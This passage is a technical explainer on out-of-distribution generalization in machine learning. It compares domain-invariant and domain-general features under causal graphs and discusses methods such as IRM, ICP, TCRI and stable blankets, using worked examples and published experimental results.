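Suppose Z_dg is always 1 or −1, and Z_spu lies between −2 and 2 in training. A classifier with the score Z_dg + 0.25 Z_spu always has the right sign in training, because 0.25 Z_spu is at most 0.5 in size. But if a new domain contains a case with Z_dg = 1 and Z_spu = −8, the score is −1 and the classifier picks the wrong class.

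For ERM to be domain-general in graph (c), Ahuja and colleagues require that the features are bounded and that every combination of Z_dg and Z_spu in a new domain has occurred in training. Under the second condition, a classifier that matches the correct one on all the training combinations is also right in the new domain, even if it puts some weight on Z_spu. Salaudeen and Koyejo leave out this condition when they summarize the result and call graph (c) the easy case. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM fails if Z_spu takes values outside the training range. They prove that it also fails in a version of graph (c) where Z_spu is a linear function of Z_dg plus bounded noise, and propose an information-bottleneck penalty for that case.

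New values of Z_dg cause an even bigger problem. Several dividing lines can fit in the gap between the classes and match the training data equally well, so no algorithm can determine from that data which one generated the labels. If a new domain contains cases that two of these lines classify differently, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error.

Both papers assign camera-trap pictures to graph (c). Ahuja and colleagues justify this by assuming that the people who labelled the pictures did not need the background. But a new camera site has a background that was never in the training set, so the guarantee for ERM does not apply. Beery and colleagues found a higher error rate at new sites, which is consistent with a model that relied on the background. I would therefore call graph (c) easy for linear regression, but easy for classification only when the training domains cover the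 spurious feature well.

### The arrows that the three graphs leave out

The appendix to Salaudeen and Koyejo explains which other arrows they exclude. The most restrictive exclusion is e → Y. If that arrow is present, the causal predictor also fails, and no feature is domain-general. Excluding it rules out every change in label frequency in graph (b) and changes in how people assign labels in all three graphs.

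They exclude e → X because the domain could then change the input in ways that neither feature captures. This often happens with images. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives the example of tissue slides, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. A function that recovers Z_dg from one hospital's slides may fail on another's. Z_spu is supposed to correlate with the label, and the stain may not, so the stain can't always be counted as part of Z_spu.

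The graphs exclude Z_spu → Y mostly by definition, because a feature that causes Y by a mechanism that doesn't change across domains belongs in Z_dg. This can give odd results. Ahuja and colleagues note that people may use the background to label a picture when the object is blurred. The background then affects the label, and it would count as domain-general for as long as the labellers kept this habit.

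Finally, e must not change an effect of Y that we want to treat as domain-general, because that effect's relation to Y would no longer be fixed. If Y has no observed causes and the domain changes all of its effects, nothing domain-general is left. This is a serious restriction in medicine, where clinics use different test kits and scanners. An effect that changes with the domain may still be worth using, as in the earlier example of the clinic with two instruments.

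The invertibility of Γ is also a strong assumption. A picture of a coyote half hidden by a bush may not contain enough information to recover the animal's shape, in which case no function of the pixels equals Z_dg.

### Hidden causes and selection

Salaudeen and Koyejo justify their list with Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two events correlate, one causes the other or they share a common cause. But none of their graphs contains a hidden common cause of Y and Z_spu, and the principle omits selection, which made animals and gusts dependent in the camera archive. Hidden common causes and selection both occur often, and they change which independence a domain-general feature satisfies.

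In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study text classifiers that should ignore some attribute A, such as the tone of a product review. The predictions should stay the same if A had been different and everything else equal. Nobody can observe the text that would have been written with a different A, so they look for an independence condition that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. Z_dg denotes the part of the text that A does not affect.

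Suppose first that we predict whether readers will find a review helpful. The text causes the votes, so Z_dg → Y. The type of product may be a hidden common cause U, because people who review books may be more upbeat (U → A) and people who buy books may vote "helpful" more often (U → Y). The path between Z_dg and A is then Z_dg → Y ← U → A. Y is a collider and blocks this path, so Z_dg ⊥ A. Conditioning on Y would open the path, so requiring independence given Y is a mistake here.

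Selection reverses this. Let S record whether a review enters the data set, and suppose both Y and A affect S, which gives Z_dg → Y → S ← A. All the data have S = 1, so we have already conditioned on the collider S and opened the path between Z_dg and A. Conditioning on Y closes this path, so the right condition is Z_dg ⊥ A | Y.

When the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, Y is the middle of a chain or fork on every path between Z_dg and A. The right condition is then Z_dg ⊥ A | Y, whether the correlation comes from a hidden cause or from selection. Kaur and colleagues derive the same conditions and add the case where the label affects the attribute:

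| Why A correlates with Y | Z_dg causes Y | Y causes Z_dg |
|---|---|---|
| Y affects A | Z_dg ⊥ A given Y | Z_dg ⊥ A given Y |
| Hidden common cause | Z_dg ⊥ A | Z_dg ⊥ A given Y |
| Selection | Z_dg ⊥ A given Y | Z_dg ⊥ A given Y |

If the domain also correlates with Z_dg, we have to condition on e in every cell. TCRI, which conditions on both Y and e, is then right in five of the six cells. It is wrong when Z_dg causes Y and a hidden common cause links Y to the spurious feature. Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that no single independence condition is valid for every way an attribute can relate to the label, so a method that always enforces the same condition will fail on some data sets.

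Even the right condition has limits. Veitch and colleagues consider only new domains with the same label frequency. When the text causes the label and there is a hidden common cause U, their guarantee also requires the effects of Z_dg and U on Y to be additive. If the two interact, the relation between Z_dg and Y can differ between domains. Their graphs also assume that Z_dg and A have no common cause. This is doubtful in their own example, since the type of product surely affects both what a review is about and its tone. They acknowledge that in such cases their method discards more information than it needs to.

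### Does the choice of condition matter in practice?

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews to carry information about an irrelevant attribute, and then switched the attribute. The label was the review score, which causes the text, so the matching penalty was the one that conditions on the label. With that penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed. The lowest share with the other penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell sharply. On another set of reviews where the label causes the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

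The penalties also affected accuracy in new domains. In the helpfulness task, only 30% of positive reviews in the training data were labeled "helpful". On test data where the figure was 80%, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with a sufficiently strong matching penalty did better on that test data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, because they no longer used a feature that predicted the label in training.

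Kaur and colleagues ran a similar comparison on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and made the lighting depend on the type of toy. The domains contained different toys, so e correlated with Z_dg and the right condition was independence given both Y and e.

| Condition enforced between features and lighting | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independence | 72.7% |
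| Independence given e | 76.2% |
| Independence given Y | 79.7% |
| Independence given Y and e | 85.4% |

The wrong conditions still beat ERM, which enforces no condition. However, Kaur and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using data from the test domain, which a real user would not have. When they increased the penalty for independence given e, accuracy fell below 40%, while accuracy with the right condition hardly changed. Getting the graph right therefore also makes the result less dependent on tuning. On coloured handwritten digits, where every domain drew its digits from the same distribution, conditioning on e as well as Y made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

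All of these experiments used recorded values of the attribute, and the experimenters knew how the correlation had arisen. Users often know neither. A statistical test can show whether an attribute correlates with the label, but Kaur and colleagues point out that when e also correlates with Z_dg, one cannot tell from the data whether the cause is an effect of the label, a hidden common cause or selection. Someone has to decide using knowledge of how the data came about, and the choice can be debatable. For a set of satellite images labelled by land use, Kaur and colleagues attribute the correlation between region and label to a hidden common cause, because some regions are over-represented where data are easy to collect. Uneven collection could also be described as selection, which would require the opposite condition if land use causes the label.

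## What is the difference between a domain-invariant and a domain-general feature?

The independences a graph implies hold in every domain the graph allows, but a learner has data from only a few of those domains. A feature may therefore have the same link to the label throughout the training data and a different link at a new hospital or camera site. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, define two terms to distinguish these cases.

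### The definitions

Let Φ be a function that turns the raw input X into a representation, such as the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. The representation is domain-invariant with respect to a set of observed domains, usually the training domains, if

Pᵉ(Y | Φ(X) = z) = Pᵉ′(Y | Φ(X) = z)

for every pair of domains e and e′ in the set and every value z that occurs in both. It is domain-general for a causal graph if the same equation holds for every pair of domains that the graph can generate.

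The two definitions differ only in the set of domains. Adding domains can make an invariant representation lose its invariance, but it cannot make any other representation invariant. In the notation of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the predictors that are invariant over all domains are a subset of those that are invariant over the training domains, and the two sets may be equal.

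The idea of invariance over unobserved domains is older than the term "domain-general". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from a structural equation model and defines the set of all environments as those that valid interventions on the model can produce. An intervention is valid if the graph stays acyclic, the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range.

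This version compares means, while the 2022 definition compares whole distributions. Suppose harvests become more variable at every level of rainfall but keep the same average. Rainfall still counts as invariant for Arjovsky and colleagues, but it doesn't meet the 2022 definition. The difference disappears for yes/no labels, because their mean determines the whole distribution.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) give a second reason for the new term "domain-general". "Domain-invariance" had become tied to one property, Y ⊥ e | Φ(X), and to the methods that search for it. Their own method also uses TCRI, so they wanted a term for the goal that did not also refer to one way of reaching it.

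### Two older meanings of "invariant"

Researchers have used "invariant" in two senses since before 2022. Some mean that the representation has the same distribution in every domain, Φ(X) ⊥ e. Others mean that the label, given the representation, has the same distribution in every domain, Y ⊥ e | Φ(X). Neither property implies the other.

A coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits shows why. Arjovsky and colleagues give each digit a binary label for whether it is below five, flip a quarter of the labels at random, and then colour the image red or green to match the label with a probability that depends on the domain. Kamath and colleagues reduce this to a model with two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour, in which both labels are equally common. Calling the label that usually goes with red "1", we get:

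| Domain | Images that are red | Red images with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Training domain 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Test domain | 50% | 10% |

Colour has the same distribution in all three domains, but its link to the label reverses. A method that only checks whether features have the same distribution in every domain would not flag colour.

Such a method may also reject a good feature. In the wheat example, rainfall has a stable link to the harvest, but some years are drier than others. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the variance of the causal feature is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. They conclude that matching the distributions of features sometimes enforces "the wrong type of invariance".

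Forcing the distributions to match also causes errors when a label is more common in some domains than in others. Suppose that deer appear in 20% of the pictures at one camera site and 60% at another. If Φ(X) has the same distribution at both sites, a classifier that uses only Φ(X) will label the same share of pictures "deer" at both. If that share is 40%, the classifier must be wrong about at least 20% of the pictures at each site, and no other share brings the sum of the two error rates below 40 percentage points. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) restate a general bound of this kind and use it to explain why methods that align features often do no better than ordinary training.

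Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, write the usual invariance criterion as a stable P(Φ(X) | Y), the distribution of the features given the label. By Bayes' rule, this makes P(Y | Φ(X)) stable only if the frequency of each label is stable too, as with the swab test for flu. This criterion also excludes rainfall, because a dry year changes the distribution of rainfall among regions with the same harvest. From here on, "invariant" refers to the label given the representation, as in the 2022 definition.

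### A spurious feature that stays constant in training

Researchers have a chance to detect the spurious feature in the coloured digits because colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Suppose instead that colour matches the label in 90% of images in both. Then 90% of red images have label 1 in each training domain, so colour is domain-invariant. The shape of the digit and the combination of shape and colour are domain-invariant too.

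Among these invariant representations, the ones that predict best in training fail in a new domain. Shape matches the label in only 75% of images because of the flipped labels, so the classifier that uses both features and does best in training follows the colour whenever they disagree. It is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% in a test domain where the colours are reversed. A classifier that uses only the shape would score 75% in both.

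A feature can have the same link to the label in every training domain and lose that link in a new one. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls these "spurious invariant features". One of its experiments uses digits whose colour is strongly tied to the label in both training domains but unrelated to it in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 60.3% accuracy in the test domain, and invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method for finding domain-invariant representations, reached 61.5%. IRM screens out features whose link to the label varies between training domains, so it could not screen out colour, whose link was the same in both.

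Adding a penalty on conditional entropy to IRM raised the accuracy to 85.7%. Conditional entropy here measures how much the representation varies among examples with the same label. The theory behind the penalty assumes that true features vary less within a class than spurious ones do, which may be false. If nearly all the cows in a data set stand on the same green grass, the background varies less than the cows' shape, and the penalty would favour the background. On the original coloured digits, the method scored only 17.5%, about the same as ordinary training (17.2%).

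### A cause without its partner

A domain-invariant feature can also fail when it is a real cause of the label. Suppose that rainfall Z₁ and fertiliser Z₂ together determine the harvest:

Y := Z₁ + Z₂

We measure both causes as deviations from their averages and assume they are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation r. In districts with rainfall Z₁, the expected amount of fertiliser is rZ₁, so the expected harvest is (1 + r)Z₁.

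Suppose farmers in all the training regions use more fertiliser where it rains more, with r = 0.5. The slope on rainfall is then 1.5 in each region. The regions may differ in other ways, such as wheat prices, but the harvest has the same distribution given rainfall in all of them, so rainfall on its own is domain-invariant.

Now take a new region where the government sends fertiliser to the driest districts, so that r = −0.5. The correct slope there is 0.5. The learned predictor, 1.5Z₁, has an error of Z₂ − 0.5Z₁, whose mean square is 1.25 − r:

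| Predictor | Squared error in training (r = 0.5) | Squared error in the new region (r = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × rainfall | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| The average harvest, for every district | 3 | 1 |
| Rainfall + fertiliser | 0 | 0 |

In the new region, the predictor based on a true cause does worse than one that ignores all features, even though rain and fertiliser still affect wheat in the same way.

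We could have seen this problem in advance from the graph, which contains the path e → Z₂ → Y. Conditioning on Z₁ does not block this path, so the graph does not imply Y ⊥ e | Z₁. The independence holds in the training data only because fertiliser and rainfall are related in the same way in all of those regions. The pair (Z₁, Z₂) contains every direct cause of Y and is domain-general.

In their 2022 paper, Salaudeen and Koyejo prove two lemmas about incomplete sets of causes. Lemma 5.1 states in words that conditioning on a subset of the causes does not guarantee generalization. The formula below it means the opposite, that conditioning on any subset of the causes gives the same label distribution in all domains. The formula appears to be missing a negation, since the proof gives a counterexample to it as printed.

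In the counterexample, the label has two independent causes, z₁ and z₂, which we can picture as the coordinates of a point. The label is 0 if the point lies inside a circle and 1 if it lies outside. Points in each domain are uniformly distributed over a square as wide as the circle, but the square's position varies between domains. If the circle has radius 1 and the square is centred on it, points with z₁ = 0 have z₂ between −1 and 1, so they all lie inside the circle. If the square is half a unit higher, z₂ runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and a quarter of the points with z₁ = 0 lie outside. The label's distribution given z₁ therefore depends on the domain.

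An incomplete set of causes can still be domain-invariant (Lemma 5.2). Suppose the training domains stretch the square sideways but never move it up or down. The relation between z₁ and the label is then the same in all of them, but it changes in the first domain where the square moves up. A change in the distribution of the missing cause is enough here, as in the two survey panels, whereas the wheat example needed a change in the correlation between the causes.

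In some graphs, domain generalization does not require a complete set of causes, although the 2022 paper also describes such a set as necessary. If fertiliser were one of the harmless hidden causes described earlier, which act like noise, rainfall alone would be domain-general, though it would predict less accurately than rainfall and fertiliser together.

### What the definition of generality costs

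As in the weather station example, training data can refute a claim that a feature is domain-general but cannot confirm it. The constant colour and the rainfall predictor both pass every invariance test one could run on their training data.

Researchers still often assume that invariance carries over to new domains. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025), a study of models whose inputs are networks of nodes and links, assumes that a predictive feature that is approximately invariant across the training domains will remain so across the wider set of environments. This is reasonable if the training domains are varied enough, which is a further assumption about the world.

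Kamath and colleagues ask what would justify inferring that a feature which is invariant across the observed domains will also be reliable in new ones. If the set of possible domains is arbitrary, nothing can, because the set could include a domain unrelated to the rest. They therefore suppose that a parameter, such as temperature, determines the distribution in each domain. It is not enough for the distribution to change continuously with the parameter. For example, a dye might keep its colour up to 40 degrees and gradually fade above that. A researcher could collect data at any number of temperatures below 40 without learning that the colour is unreliable.

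It is enough to assume that the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, a stronger kind of smoothness that rules out cases like the dye, where they are constant over one stretch and change over another. Under this assumption, Kamath and colleagues prove that for finite sets of inputs and labels, almost any two or more training domains identify exactly the representations that are invariant over the whole family. This holds because a non-constant analytic function takes the same value at two randomly chosen points with probability zero. In the two-bit model, for example, any two domains with different colour correlations suffice.

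This result assumes that we know each training distribution exactly. With a finite sample, it is hard to tell a link that differs slightly between domains from one that doesn't differ. The result also requires one smooth formula to cover all future domains, which is hard to defend for hospitals or countries. Other guarantees, including the one for linear IRM, require a minimum number of sufficiently varied training domains. Vuong and colleagues conclude that with few training domains, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalization.

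The data cannot show whether a feature is domain-general. The answer depends on the causal graph, so calling a feature "domain-general" without naming a graph is an incomplete claim. Two analysts may have the same harvest data and agree that the slope on rainfall is 1.5 in every region. One thinks that the relation between fertiliser and rainfall is the same everywhere and calls rainfall domain-general. The other thinks that governments can change this relation, adds an arrow from e to fertiliser, and rejects rainfall on its own as a domain-general feature.

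The definition of a domain-general feature can also be stricter than a user needs, because failing in one conceivable domain disqualifies a feature. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) acknowledge that their method discards information that is not domain-general but would have stayed reliable in the domains a user expects. They add that ordinary training may suffice for users who need only domain-invariance. For example, a classifier has less reason to ignore the background if the camera will never move.

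### Is a stable link enough to make a feature useful?

A feature can have a stable link to the label and still predict it poorly. The extreme case is a constant representation, which gives every input the same value. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a regression on no features is invariant in their example but has little predictive power. When the label causes the features and the label's frequency is fixed across domains, as in the anticausal graph, a constant representation is also domain-general.

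Invariance alone also doesn't determine which of several stable features a learner should use. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which has an invariant link to the label on its own. Their combined link to the label changes between domains, so a learner has to pick one. X₂ gives no information about the label when it equals zero, and how often that happens depends on the domain. If zeros are rare in training, a predictor based on X₂ has lower training error than one based on X₁, but it has higher error in domains where zeros are common. The error of the X₁ predictor is the same in every domain.

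*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing features that are both sufficient and necessary for the label. In the paper's example of recognizing cats, seeing a cat's feet is sufficient but not necessary, because a picture may not show them. Pointy ears are necessary but not sufficient, since foxes have them too. A short mouth is both sufficient and necessary if the task includes only cats and foxes.

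If every training picture of a cat shows its feet, then no training picture without cat feet contains a cat. In a new domain with cats lying in long grass, a picture can contain a cat without showing its feet. The feature "cat feet" was domain-invariant on the training set, but it is not domain-general because its link to the label changed in the new domain.

To measure both properties at once, Yang and colleagues use Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For two values c and c̄ of a feature C, it is the probability that the label would be y if we set the feature to c, and would not be y if we set it to c̄. No data set shows both outcomes for the same case, but under two assumptions the PNS reduces to a difference that we can estimate:

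PNS(c, c̄) = P(Y = y | C = c) − P(Y = y | C = c̄)

One assumption, monotonicity, is that changing the feature from c̄ to c never moves the label away from y. The other, exogeneity, is that the label has the same distribution whether we set the feature to a value or observe that value.

The formula assumes exogeneity, which spurious features violate. In the first training domain of coloured digits, 90% of red images and 10% of green images have label 1, so the formula gives a PNS of 0.8. The true value is zero, because changing an image's colour does not change its label. The estimate therefore separates causes from spurious features only if we have already ruled out the spurious ones.

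Cheng and Li apply the criterion to a learned representation by dividing it into segments and testing each one for necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, they replace the segment with one from another image and check whether the classifier gets the answer wrong. To test sufficiency, they keep the segment, replace all the others, and check whether the answer is still right. They then rank the segments by their results in the worst training domain, keep the best few, and train a new classifier on those.

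In one experiment, the training images were handwritten digits that were clean, noisy, blurred or low in contrast, and the test digits were rotated, inverted, thickened or thinned. With three segments, the method averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for IRM and 57.9% for ordinary training. On PACS, a benchmark of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, the method averaged 91.4% and ordinary training 83.5%.

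These gains are large but are weak evidence that the method removes spurious features. The digit experiment applies each transformation equally to every class, so no feature like colour is tied to the label. The two tests also measure what the classifier relies on, which may not be what causes the label. If a classifier had learned to use a spurious colour whose relation to the label was the same in every domain, it would fail when the colour segment changed and succeed when only that segment remained, so the segment would get a high score. Cheng and Li's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the relation between spurious factors and the label varies across domains.

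Vuong and colleagues also discuss necessity, but they mean conditions for generalization rather than properties of a feature. One such condition is that the representation retains all the information in X about the invariant features. Otherwise, no classifier built on it can be optimal in every domain. Rainfall without fertiliser fails this condition, even though it is domain-invariant in training. A representation that retains this information along with spurious features meets the condition, but the classifier then has to learn to ignore the spurious features.

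This is a reason to be careful with penalties that compress the representation. Vuong and colleagues trained on the photos, art and cartoons in PACS and tested on the sketches. When they raised the weight of a compression penalty from 1 to 100, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. With photos as the test domain, it hardly changed (97.7% against 97.5%). They suggest that strong compression favours simple features such as textures and backgrounds over shapes, and sketches contain little besides shape. Penalizing conditional entropy, another form of compression, had raised accuracy by 24 points on the digits with a constant colour. Compression helps when it discards spurious features rather than causes, but the two can be equally invariant in the training domains.

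## How do methods search for features with an invariant link to the label?

The direct causes of a label predict it in the same way in every domain where the label's mechanism is unchanged. So if a set of features predicts the label differently in two such domains, it cannot be the complete set of direct causes. Peters and colleagues used this fact to build invariant causal prediction (ICP), which searches for causes by elimination and needs no causal graph.

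### Testing every subset

ICP has three steps:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, predict Y from that subset and test whether the best weights and the distribution of the errors are the same in every domain.
2. Keep every subset that passes.
3. Return only the features that appear in all of the kept subsets.

The earlier Gaussian system has one cause of Y, Z_dg, and one effect, Z_spu. With unlimited data from its two training domains, the four tests come out as follows:

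| Subset | Best weights (s = 0.1; s = 0.2) | Error variance (s = 0.1; s = 0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.0725; 0.1025 | reject |
| Z_dg | 1; 1 | 0.0625; 0.0625 | keep |
| Z_spu | 0.88; 0.72 | 0.0088; 0.0288 | reject |
| Both | (0.14, 0.86); (0.39, 0.61) | 0.0086; 0.0244 | reject |

Only {Z_dg} passes, so ICP returns the true cause.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a subset that is invariant, then with probability at least 95% every feature ICP returns is a direct cause. The complete set of direct causes passes its own test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the intersection ICP returns contains only direct causes. Errors in the other tests don't affect this guarantee, so ICP needs no correction for testing many subsets. ICP also doesn't need faithfulness, but it does need the domain to leave the label's mechanism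 unchanged.

The drawback of this guarantee is that ICP often returns no features. With a single domain, every set of features trivially passes the invariance test, including the empty set, so the intersection of the passing sets is empty. The intersection is also empty if the two domains differ only in the noise on Z_spu, because the distribution of Y is then the same in both and the empty set passes along with {Z_dg}. Disturbing an effect of Y therefore doesn't show which features are causes, although it can rule out the effect itself as a cause.

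Small samples have a similar effect. With 50 examples from each domain, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference between variances of 0.0725 and 0.1025 only about a quarter of the time, and the empty set would pass the rest of the time.

Peters and colleagues give conditions under which ICP finds all the direct causes of Y in a linear Gaussian system. One condition is that every variable except Y is intervened on separately. In some graphs a single intervention is enough, if it acts on a direct cause that all the other direct causes point to and the coefficients do not happen to cancel.

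ICP's guarantee is about causes, and a true cause can still be a bad predictor. In the earlier circle example, the training domains only stretched the square of points sideways. A version of ICP with a suitable nonlinear test would keep both {z₁} and {z₁, z₂}, and return the feature they share, z₁. This feature is a cause of the label, but a predictor that uses only z₁ fails once the square moves up.

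The test can also be too strict for prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that ICP can reject every subset of features when the noise in Y differs between domains, even though the best prediction rule stays the same.

### Why the search scales badly

A set of d features has 2ᵈ subsets, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Peters and colleagues suggest stopping the search as soon as the empty set passes or two kept subsets have no feature in common. They also suggest assuming that Y has at most a few causes, or first discarding features that a sparse regression on the pooled data does not use. But when the answer is not empty, ICP still has to test all the remaining subsets.

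Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that the problem itself is hard, not just ICP's way of solving it. They consider the simpler question of whether, given the exact covariances of all variables in two domains, any subset has best linear weights that are the same in both and not all zero. This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It stays NP-hard even when the data determine the right answer uniquely. More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact.

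They conclude that finding invariant predictors is fundamentally harder than finding sparse ones, for which fast approximate methods predict well under mild conditions. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that the search is hard on a typical data set about harvests or hospital patients.

Fast methods thus have to assume more. Gu and colleagues propose ordinary pooled regression with a penalty on each feature's weight:

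average squared error + γ Σⱼ vⱼ |βⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the weight on feature j, and vⱼ is an upper bound on how much predictions change between domains when a model includes that feature. Computing vⱼ over small subsets takes little computation, and it is enough to recover the causes under some conditions on how the variables depend on one another. Setting γ to zero gives the pooled predictor, and a large γ gives the causal one. Intermediate values suit users who expect moderate shifts. If cows stand on grass in 95% of pictures in one domain and 70% in another, ICP drops the background, even though the background would still help prediction in any domain where that share stays above 50%. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) also replaces the search over subsets with a continuous optimization problem. The NP-hardness result suggests that its speed also depends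 on extra conditions.

### Keeping the effects that stay stable

Suppose that only the spread of Z_dg differs between the two Gaussian domains, and the noise on Z_spu stays at 0.1. The subset {Z_dg, Z_spu} now passes as well, with weights of (0.14, 0.86) in both domains. ICP still returns Z_dg, which gives a squared error of 0.0625, while a predictor that used both features would have an error of 0.0086. Discarding Z_spu therefore increases the error if nothing ever disturbs that feature.

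An analyst who knows the graph can tell which effects of Y are safe to use as predictors. Pfister and colleagues defined a set called the stable blanket for this purpose. To build it, Kühne and colleagues first mark as forbidden every direct effect of Y that has an arrow from e, along with all descendants of those effects. The stable blanket then consists of Y's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those remaining effects.

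In the wheat example, tariffs make the price of wheat forbidden, and the price of flour with it. Straw is also an effect of the harvest. Suppose the amount of straw depends on the size of the harvest and on whether farmers planted a tall or a short variety, and that this relationship is the same in every domain. The stable blanket is then rainfall, straw and variety. Variety is included because the same amount of straw indicates a smaller harvest if the wheat was tall.

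Kühne and colleagues prove that in every domain the graph allows, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected error of all predictors that avoid forbidden features. It is therefore never worse than the best predictor based only on the direct causes.

Sometimes no useful subset is stable, but a different calculation is. Graph surgery, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria introduced in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2019), handles some of these cases. For example, suppose that smoking raises the risk of a disease and also makes doctors more likely to prescribe a drug, but the records omit smoking. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe the drug, and both the disease and the drug affect whether a patient feels pain:

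e → drug ← smoking → disease → pain ← drug

Conditioning on the drug opens the path from e through smoking to the disease, and conditioning on pain opens a path too. Only the empty set is invariant. Graph surgery deletes the arrows into the drug, as if someone had assigned it from outside, and predicts with

P(disease | pain, do(drug)) ∝ P(disease) · P(pain | disease, drug).

Neither factor on the right depends on how hospitals prescribe, and we can estimate both from training data. If 20% of patients have the disease, and pain affects 90% of untreated patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, the formula gives an untreated patient in pain a 69% chance of having the disease at every hospital.

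All this depends on having the right graph. Kühne and colleagues tested the stable blanket on a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a coloured lamp shines on sensors at three positions. The label came from a sensor at the first position, and an opponent could interfere with the sensors at the third. According to a graph based on the device's published description, only the lamp settings were in the stable blanket. But statistical tests rejected some of the independences this graph implies, perhaps because background light reaches all the sensors. Adding background light to the graph puts the sensors at the second position in the stable blanket too.

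They also tried a method that needs no graph. It averages predictors over the feature subsets that pass an invariance test and predict well. From three training domains, it selected exactly the larger set. Its error was the lowest, tied with that of a predictor given that set in advance, except when the opponent could make only the weakest changes. This result is encouraging but comes from a single device. In the Gaussian system where only Z_dg varied, the same method would choose both features, so it would fail if a new domain disturbed Z_spu, while ICP's more cautious answer would still hold.

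### Invariant risk minimization

These methods all start from a list of meaningful variables. A camera-trap picture supplies only pixels, and no subset of pixels is the coyote's shape. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore learns a function Φ that turns the picture into features, together with a final layer w that turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e, Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem on two levels:

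minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other final layer has a lower loss on Φ than w does.

The constraint requires that a single final layer on top of Φ be the best one for every hospital, even if each hospital could train its own. If the hospitals would put different weights on some feature, Φ has to leave that feature out or change it.

This problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means training a new final layer for every candidate Φ. Measuring the distance between the domains' best layers does not work well either. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best layers compensate with ever larger weights, and the distance jumps when the feature finally disappears. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and fixes the final layer at the number 1:

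minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that domain. For the pooled predictor in the original Gaussian system, the best multiplier is 1.16 in the quieter domain and 0.92 in the noisier one, so the predictor is penalized. For Z_dg with a weight of 1, the best multiplier is 1 in both domains, so there is no penalty. The only other linear predictor with no penalty always predicts zero and has a higher training error, so IRMv1 with a large λ finds the causal predictor here.

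IRM was meant to find features with an invariant link to the label even when the input mixes them with other features. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for inputs that are a linear mixture of causal and spurious features. It requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training domains, where d is the number of input variables and r is the number of independent features that Φ extracts. With 1,000 input variables and ten features, that is more than 1,090 domains. They call this requirement pessimistic and report that two domains are often enough in practice. They had no guarantee for nonlinear mixtures, such as photographs.

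IRM also requires knowing which domain each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which instead uses auxiliary information to learn how to divide the examples into domains.

### Too few domains

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found the exact number of domains that IRM needs in a simple model. The label is 1 or −1, and the frequency of each value is the same in every domain. The label causes both the domain-general and the spurious features, as in the anticausal graph. Each feature equals the label times a mean, plus normal noise. Only the spurious features' means and noise levels vary between domains.

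Suppose the features are an animal's shape, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. The noise in each feature has variance 1, both labels are equally common, and the mean for shape is 1. The means for ground and sky are 1 and 0.5 in one training domain, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Each background feature's link to the label varies between the domains, but the sum of the two features has a mean of 1.5 in both. A representation can therefore include the sum without violating IRM's constraint.

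| Features in Φ | Error rate in both training domains | Error rate if both background links reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Ground + sky | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Shape, and ground + sky | 7.2% | 53.4% |

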